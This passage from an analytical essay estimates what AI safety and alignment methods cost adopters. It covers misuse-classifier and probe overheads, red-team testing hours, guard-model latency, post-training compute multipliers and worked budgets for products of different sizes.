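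The two figures are close, but the team ran the final system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to use than Opus 4. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. If Sonnet cost a fifth as much to serve as Opus, for instance, an overhead of 1% would become 5%. The "about 1%" figure therefore applies to a large, expensive model.

### The cost of a two-stage check

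Both cheaper systems use a cheap check on everything and an expensive one on whatever looks suspicious. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and p the share of exchanges passed on. If those exchanges are of average length, the average cost per exchange is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In the version with two classifiers, the small one cost about a third as much as the large one (c₂) and passed on about 10% of requests (p). The average cost is then c₂/3 + 0.1c₂, or 0.433c₂. The small classifier accounts for 0.333/0.433 of this, or 77%, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Even if it had passed on almost nothing, the saving would have been only the other 23%. To save much more, the team needed a cheaper first check, which a probe provides.

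With a probe, c₁ is close to zero and p was 5.5%, so the average cost is about 0.055c₂, which is 7.9 times less than 0.433c₂. This is in line with the eightfold reduction in the paper. The total reduction is more than fortyfold compared with the single classifier for whole exchanges.

The formula also shows how much of the earlier 5.4-fold reduction came from the two-stage design. Running the large classifier on everything would cost c₂, so screening with the small one first reduces the cost by a factor of 1/0.433, or 2.3. The remaining factor of about 2.3 must have come from a newer classifier and more efficient serving software. Cunningham and colleagues put that factor at 3, which would make the total reduction almost sevenfold, and they don't explain the difference. Either way, an adopter that copied the design but not the software would get less than half of the 5.4-fold reduction.

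The saving also depends on the adopter's traffic. In offline tests by Cunningham and colleagues, adding the probe looked up to 100 times cheaper than running the large classifier on everything. On real traffic, the probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, which makes the saving about 18-fold. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If a chemistry tutoring service had to pass on half of its exchanges, the check would cost nine times as much as at 5.5%, raising an overhead of 1% to 9%.

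A method can also add refusals of harmless requests, which don't appear on a compute bill. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in these refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In the newer paper, however, the last-generation system refused 0.073%, and the drop from that baseline is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

### What Anthropic left out, and what testing cost

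Cunningham and colleagues report the compute for checking requests more carefully than most, but only as ratios. They don't give a cost in dollars, the sizes of the Claude models, or the delay a user would notice. They also omit the compute for generating the training examples, training the classifiers, and testing versions they dropped.

Probes cost almost nothing to run, but training them costs more because the main model has to process all the training text to produce the activations they learn from. Cunningham and colleagues recomputed these activations during training because saving and loading them took longer. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long texts cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for probe designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

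Staff time is also missing, but the list of contributions shows that 14 of the 29 authors worked on the infrastructure for running the probes and classifiers. A method that adds 1% to the compute bill can still need a lot of engineering.

Anthropic does report how long people spent trying to get past the safeguards, a cost that many papers would leave out.

| Test | Estimated hours | Payments | Payment per hour |
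|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | 4,720 | $95,000 | $20 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 3,700 | $55,000 | $15 |
| Final system of 2026 | 1,736 | Total not given; top prize up to $35,000 | – |

Sharma and colleagues roughly estimated the hours from usage logs and participants' own reports. Their 90% interval for the prototype is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, or $13 to $29 an hour. The figure for the public demonstration covers only the 339 people who got past at least one question.

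These rates are low because Anthropic paid almost entirely for success, so most participants worked for nothing. The 1,736 hours for the final system would cost about $35,000 at $20 an hour, or $260,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for an AI researcher. Anthropic had 800 applicants for its first programme, but a less well-known company may have to pay testers by the hour. It would also have to pay staff to choose the participants, run the programme and review the reports.

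An adopter should also check whether the reported overhead is for the version that people tested. In the 2025 paper, participants in the first programme attacked the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 23.7% overhead is for a later version, which the paper evaluates with automated tests. The 2026 paper reports both human testing and overhead for the final system, but any substantial change to the safeguard requires a new round of testing.

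### Probes compared with separate guards

Other teams have also found probes cheap. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash at judging the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Flash. The system accepted the probe's score if it was very low or very high, and ran Flash only on requests with scores in between. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the two-stage formula, Flash must have handled about 2% of the requests. If running Flash on every request doubled the cost of serving, the combination would add about 2%, close to Anthropic's figure. The protection may not be equivalent, however, because Kramár and colleagues checked only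 inputs, and they say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) measured how long probes and separate guards took on the same 2,000 prompts. The main model had 3 billion parameters, and each separate guard checked the prompt before the main model started.

| Set-up | Time per request (ms) | Increase | Peak memory (GB) |
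|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 26.4 | – | 6.5 |
| With the simplest probe | 29.7 | 12% | 6.5 |
| With the most accurate probe | 40.3 | 52% | 7.0 |
| With a 780-million-parameter guard | 88.3 | 234% | 8.0 |
| With a 7-billion-parameter guard | 100.3 | 280% | 21.1 |
| With an 8-billion-parameter guard | 123.2 | 366% | 22.8 |

The most accurate probe nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter guard on one safety benchmark, with an F1 score of 88.6 against 88.9. The memory figures are useful as they stand, since an adopter has to keep a separate guard loaded no matter how many requests arrive.

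The percentages are much less useful because the main model wrote only one token per request, which made the baseline unrealistically short. The largest guard added 97 milliseconds and the most accurate probe added 14. If the model took three seconds to write a full answer, the same delays would add about 3% and 0.5%. Two of the guards were also more than twice the size of the model they protected, whereas Anthropic's classifiers were smaller than the models they protected.

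Meyoyan and Del Corro also report throughput, the number of requests processed per second. But they sent requests one at a time, so these figures are just the reciprocals of the delays and add no information about capacity. For example, 1,000 milliseconds divided by a delay of 26.43 milliseconds gives the reported 37.84 requests per second.

### Timing one request at a time

Academic papers often time requests this way because it is simple and needs little hardware. Yin and colleagues report a delay of only 5% for DoubtProbe, even though it makes four extra calls to a 72-billion-parameter language model for every request. The calls run while the main model is writing its answer, so the verdict usually arrives at about the same time. The system holds the answer back until the verdict arrives.

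Yin and colleagues sampled five harmless and five harmful prompts, sent them one at a time and timed each three times per method. An otherwise idle server has room for four more calls, but on a busy server they would compete with other users' requests and probably reduce capacity by far more than 5%. Users who are accustomed to reading the answer as the model writes it would also have to wait for the verdict before seeing a word, and measuring the time to the end of the answer doesn't capture that wait.

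Fifteen timings per scenario are also too few to show how long the slowest 1% of requests would take. For the comparison with other guards, Yin and colleagues ran most methods on their own server but used an outside service for three versions of Llama Guard. The reported overheads of 33% to 50% may therefore partly reflect the network and that service's workload.

The way a server runs requests can greatly change how fast a model appears to be. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one 8-billion-parameter model on the same 256 prompts in three set-ups. The model produced 24 tokens per second when it handled one prompt at a time, 654 in batches of 32, and 13,393 with specialised serving software. A delay measured in the slowest set-up is therefore a poor guide to what the same check would cost in the fastest.

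When a server handles many requests at once, a method's overhead can be lower or higher than a test on single requests suggests. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a probe-like guard that runs inside the serving software. If the software has to pause to collect a risk score, every request in the batch may have to wait, which can add much more delay than calculating the score. The team designed the guard to avoid this delay and measured an overhead of 0.82% to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters. An adopter who added a probe without avoiding such pauses could lose more capacity than the probe's operation count suggests.

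Some teams test under load. *Persona Guardrail* reports delays at 5 to 50 requests per second. The median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of requests finished within about 61 milliseconds. These figures cover only the guard, not the network or the rest of the application. Before prompts reached the guard, the system rejected the 2.1% that were too long.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports a heavier test on a single processor. At 194 requests per second, half of the requests finished within 480 milliseconds and 99% within 900, with no errors. An older model on less specialised software failed on 13% of requests under load. This problem might never appear when requests arrive one at a time.

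An adopter can run a similar test on its own servers, with and without the check, raising the load until the delay becomes unacceptable. The highest rates the servers can handle with acceptable delay in the two runs are the R₀ and R₁ needed to calculate the cost per request.

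## How far off is a budget drawn from the paper?

A brief search in December 2026 found no study or company account comparing what adopters expected an alignment method to cost with what they spent. The closest evidence comes from surveys of companies' overall AI spending, which ranges from developer tools to rented processors.

In McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, 93% of respondents said they had exceeded their AI budgets. The article doesn't give the size of the overruns, and MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement* reports that the survey had only 75 respondents. Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026) reports that 11% of organisations could forecast their AI costs to within 10%, down from 15%. That survey was larger, with 396 organisations according to CIO Dive, but Mavvrik sells cost-management software and benefits from alarming results. In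 an earlier Mavvrik survey, reported by CFO Dive, 56% of companies missed their forecasts by 11% to 25%, and 24% missed them by more than half.

Some organisations couldn't make the comparison, because about 11% did not know what their own department had spent on AI in 2025 (Gartner, 2026). A few cases are extreme. Uber is believed to have used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to ITPro's *IT leaders are being stung by "unexpected" AI costs*. At that rate it would have spent three times the budget by the end of the year.

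A typical miss of 11% to 25% is small compared with a development multiplier of 5.6. But a company forecasting its software bill has price lists and old invoices, while an adopter with only a paper may have just one figure in GPU-hours. Without records from real adopters, the best way to see how wrong that figure could be is to build a budget around it.

### A budget built on Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues list 7,128 GPU-hours for the final post-training of Olmo 3 32B Instruct: 647 for SFT, 775 for DPO and 5,706 for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis gives an H100 rental price of $2.82 an hour in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At that price, the final runs cost $20,100.

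The 7,128 hours do not include an earlier SFT stage that the Instruct model shares with the Think model. An adopter starting from its own base model would need that stage too. For Olmo 3, it consisted of two runs that took 18,070 GPU-hours, or $51,000. The budget below assumes that the adopter can start from a model that has already had this training.

Development comes next, and the result depends heavily on which multiplier the adopter uses.

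| Multiplier | Source | All compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The final run alone | $20,100 |
| 1.6 | Hugging Face's SmolLM3, from a working recipe | $32,200 |
| 5.6 | The whole Olmo 3 project | $112,600 |
| 15.3 | Olmo 3, with each stage's own multiplier | $306,900 |

The last row multiplies the hours for each stage (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) by that stage's multiplier. The multipliers pool both model sizes and both versions, so the true figure for the Instruct model could be higher or lower.

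In the Olmo 3 accounts, development is all the computing outside the listed final runs, so it already includes any repeats with a new seed. An adopter that uses 5.6 or 15.3 would count any repeats twice if it also budgeted for them separately. SmolLM3's multiplier of 1.6 leaves only 0.6 of a run for everything besides the final run, which isn't enough for one full repeat, so an adopter using it needs a separate line for repeats.

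The next table adds the other costs for a medium-sized product. Olmo 3's post-training doesn't make each request more expensive to serve, so the last line applies only if the adopter also checks every exchange for misuse. That line is based on the two overheads Anthropic reported, 23.7% for its 2025 classifiers and about 1% for their replacement. The budget excludes the cost of building the check.

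| Cost | Input | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 7,128 GPU-hours at $2.82 | Measured hours, market price | $20,100 |
| Development | 4.6 times the final run | Measured for Olmo 3, assumed for the adopter | $92,500 |
| Repeated runs | Inside development | Assumed | – |
| Labels | 10,000 preference pairs at $3.50 | Assumed | $35,000 |
| Staff | 6 person-months at $25,000 | Time assumed, wage from METR | $150,000 |
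| Checking requests for a year | 1% or 23.7% of a $1 million serving bill | Bill assumed, overheads from Anthropic | $10,000 or $237,000 |
| Total | | | $307,600 or $534,600 |

The total is 15 times the cost of the final run with the cheaper check, and 27 times with the more expensive one. These multiples overstate the likely error, because most organisations would budget for their engineers. An adopter that forecast its staff, label and serving costs correctly, and took only the compute cost from the paper, would plan for $215,100. With the cheaper check it would spend $307,600, an overrun of 43%. With a multiplier of 15.3 it would spend $501,900, or 2.3 times the plan.

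Underestimating staff time could easily cause a larger overrun. If the adopter had also budgeted one person-month for work that took six, it would have planned for $90,100 and spent 3.4 times as much. A paper that reported its GPU-hours for development would have prevented the 43% overrun, but not this one.

### Small products and very large ones

Projects with the same final run can have very different budgets. In the table below, the number of labels, staff time, serving bills and multiplier are assumptions.

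| Cost | Small product | Very large product |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $20,100 | $20,100 |
| Development | $12,100 (multiplier of 1.6) | $286,800 (multiplier of 15.3) |
| Repeated runs | $20,100 (one extra run) | Inside development |
| Labels | $12,500 (1,000 pairs) | $843,000 (100,000 pairs, expert raters) |
| Staff | $75,000 (3 person-months) | $3 million (10 people for a year) |
| Annual serving bill without the check | $20,000 | $1 billion |
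| Check at 1% | $200 | $10 million |
| Check at 23.7% | $4,700 | $237 million |
| Total, excluding the serving bill itself | $140,000 or $144,500 | $14.2 million or $241 million |

A serving bill of $1 billion is large but plausible. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, though that includes more than serving. A company of that size would probably train a larger model than Olmo 3, which would raise the figures in the first two lines.

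Staff time makes up more than half of the total cost of the small product. For the medium-sized product, it costs more than compute if the multiplier is below about 7.5. That threshold falls to 2.5 if engineers cost $50 an hour instead of $150. Compute would also cost more than staff time for a reasoning model. The Think version of Olmo 3 32B took 96,561 GPU-hours of its own post-training, 13.5 times as many as the Instruct version. At a multiplier of 5.6, its compute would cost $1.5 million, ten times the staff bill.

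Labels become the largest cost only if the adopter buys many of them or needs specialists. With the medium-sized product's other inputs and the cheaper check, labels start to cost more than staff time at about 56,000 pairs from crowdworkers, or 17,000 pairs from experts paid $50 an hour. From about 30,000 expert pairs, they cost more than staff and compute together.

The cost of checking requests hardly matters for the small product, where the more expensive check adds about $4,500 a year. For the medium-sized product, all other costs total $297,600. A check with a 23.7% overhead costs more than that in one year if the serving bill is above $1.26 million, while a check with a 1% overhead does so only if the bill is nearly $30 million. For the very large product, the cheaper check saves $227 million a year. Tripling all of that product's training compute would add about $614,000, roughly what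 the cheaper check saves in a day.

### Does an adopter really pay all this?

Several of these inputs come from teams that were inventing or combining methods. A team adopting a method can avoid some of their costs, perhaps even without the published details. Denain and Wu point out that just knowing something is possible tells a team where to look, although their data aren't enough to determine how much followers save in practice.

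The SFT settings in a published recipe do seem safe to copy. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* used one SFT learning rate for all five sizes of Qwen3, and a test of five rates placed it in a stable range. The DPO settings didn't transfer reliably between sizes or datasets. Suppose the adopter copies the SFT settings and trains once. For DPO, it runs the shortened search of 18 settings described earlier, which takes 7.5 times the compute of one run. For reinforcement learning, it allows for one failed full-length run. The three stages then take about 17,900 GPU-hours, a multiplier of 2.5.

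This reduces the compute bill from $112,600 to $50,400. It also reduces the medium-sized product's total by a fifth if the adopter uses the cheaper check. The allowance for reinforcement learning is a guess, and a lucky team would need only one run. The adopter may also save on evaluation. In the Qwen3 experiments, benchmarks that score conversation ranked the DPO settings similarly, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. An adopter that mainly cares about conversation could therefore choose its settings using only one or two of these benchmarks. Tests with fixed answers agreed far less, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.27, so relying on one or two of them would be risky.

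Organisations that already train models have working code and people who understand it. If that halved the six person-months, it would save $75,000, more than the open recipe saves on compute. Processors they already own are a smaller advantage than they seem, because the new project displaces other work unless the machines would otherwise sit idle.

The published hours also depend on good infrastructure. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the software added a new prompt to each batch as soon as an answer finished, instead of waiting for the longest one. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this avoided 54% waste. Even so, the processors updating the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers. If the 54% estimate also applied to the Instruct model, a team with simpler software would need 2.2 times as many hours to generate the answers. That would add about $9,400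 to each full run, so the paper's final-run figure would be too low for that team even without development costs.

Sharing development among several products lowers the cost of each, but does not always lower the ratio of that cost to the cost of the final run. If four products use one trained model, each pays a quarter of both the development cost and the final run, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio falls when each product has its own final run and labels but shares the tuning and staff work. Four such products would each pay about $116,000 before serving costs, or 5.8 times the cost of the final run, compared with 14.8 times for a product on its own. This is the best case because it assumes that settings found for one product work for the other three. The reversals between datasets in the Qwen3 experiments suggest that each product would need at least a small search of its own.

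Waiting for a redesign can save more than any of this. Anthropic took about a year to cut its overhead from 23.7% to about 1%, and the same cut would save the medium-sized product $227,000 a year, twice its whole compute bill. But an adopter can't know whether a cheaper version will appear, and its product would have no check while it waited. Anthropic also reached the 1% with traffic to an expensive model and with serving software that the adopter may not have.

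### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the whole budget fell at that rate, an adopter who waited a year would pay about $24,000 instead of $307,600.

Roodman and Bye measured only the cost of running models, which excludes engineers' wages, human labels and the rent for training processors. That rent has risen recently. SemiAnalysis gives contract prices for an H100 of $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. The midpoint rose by about 40%, the same increase the firm reported in *The Great GPU Shortage*.

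The rate at which prices fall also varies. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another.

Where the adopter does pay to run models, the fees are often a small part of the bill, so a fall in their price saves little. In the earlier labelling example, the AI judge cost $100 out of about $12,000, so a 13-fold fall in its price would save $92. In METR's experiment with coding agents, processor time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so a 13-fold fall in model fees would cut the cost of a run by 9% to 28%.

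Serving is the one large item that should get much cheaper, but the adopter usually has to switch to a newer model that reaches the old score for less, and that model needs its own post-training. Switching would be well worth it for the medium-sized product, because a 13-fold reduction would save $923,000 a year on a $1 million serving bill, while the switch would cost $297,600 if the adopter had to repeat every other item in the budget. The small product would save $18,500 a year but could spend $140,000 on the switch, so it would do better to keep the old model.

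Cheaper models don't guarantee a smaller bill either. Rita Sallam, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that the cost per completed task is rising even as unit prices seem to fall, because agents take more steps and reason for longer. The number of tokens is also hard to predict, and McKinsey writes that it can vary by up to 30 times for the same task. An adopter's bill for a safety check that reads every token would vary with that number.

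### When the cheaper-looking method costs more

An adopter choosing between two methods might not mind if both papers understated the cost by the same factor, since the cheaper one would still be cheaper. The trouble is that the factors differ. If F is the compute for the final run and m is the development multiplier, method A needs more compute than method B whenever

$$m_A F_A > m_B F_B$$

No study cited here has measured such a reversal between two alignment methods, so the example below is invented. Method A combines the final run from Olmo 3's DPO stage with the search from the Qwen3 experiments. Method B has a longer final run but works at its default settings.

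| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 775 GPU-hours, $2,200 | 3,000 GPU-hours, $8,500 |
| Tuning | 18 settings, most stopped at 30% | None |
| All compute | $16,400 | $8,500 |
| Engineer's time on tuning and checks | 40 hours, $6,000 | 8 hours, $1,200 |
| Total | $22,400 | $9,700 |

A costs about a quarter as much as B if only the final runs are counted, but more than twice as much once tuning is included. This result depends on B's defaults. If the adopter had to train B twice, the two methods would need about the same compute. If B needed the same search as A, its compute would cost $63,000.

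Adopters can rarely check whether a method's defaults are good enough, because papers tend to report only the best setting. However, *PLC-DPO* (2026), which presents a variant of DPO for unreliable preference labels, reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model retrained at 24 settings, with one of six hyperparameters changed at a time. Win rates against plain DPO ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%, and the default settings reached 58.3%. An adopter who skipped tuning would therefore score about 6 points below the best setting but still beat DPO. The default is slightly below the average of 59.3%, so the inventors evidently didn't choose it for having the highest of these scores.

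The sweep covers only one model and doesn't test combinations of hyperparameters. A win rate against DPO also doesn't mean much unless someone tuned DPO for the same model. But with both the default score and the range, an adopter can at least decide whether 6 points are worth another 24 runs.

A method that costs little to set up can also cost more overall. Suppose one check costs $20,000 to set up and adds 23.7% to the serving bill, while another costs $200,000 and adds 1%. Over one year, the first is cheaper only if the serving bill is below about $793,000. Over three years, that threshold falls to about $264,000 a year. Neither check is cheaper for every reader, but if the papers describing them reported the set-up cost and the overhead, readers could work out which is cheaper for them.

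### A paper is not a price quotation

Researchers could fairly object that they publish papers to show that an idea works, not to quote a price. They don't know the adopter's wages, label requirements or traffic. For the medium-sized product with the cheaper check, those items make up 63% of the budget, and the researchers could not have disclosed them.

The objection is weaker for the other 37%, which is compute. An inventor's GPU-hours won't match the adopter's, but they show whether a method took two attempts or two hundred. The inventors are often the only people who could know this, and they can report it without predicting anyone else's bill.

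The objection fails when a paper claims that its method is cheaper or more efficient than another. Its authors have chosen to compare costs, and comparing final runs can favor the wrong method, as the invented example shows. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models under a fixed budget, describes a fuller comparison. Its cost table has separate entries for final training, hyperparameter search, and total development and evaluation, along with two kinds of set-up work that its own method needs. The table has the same entries for the competing methods, so a reader can check whether the method with the cheapest final run was also the cheapest to develop.
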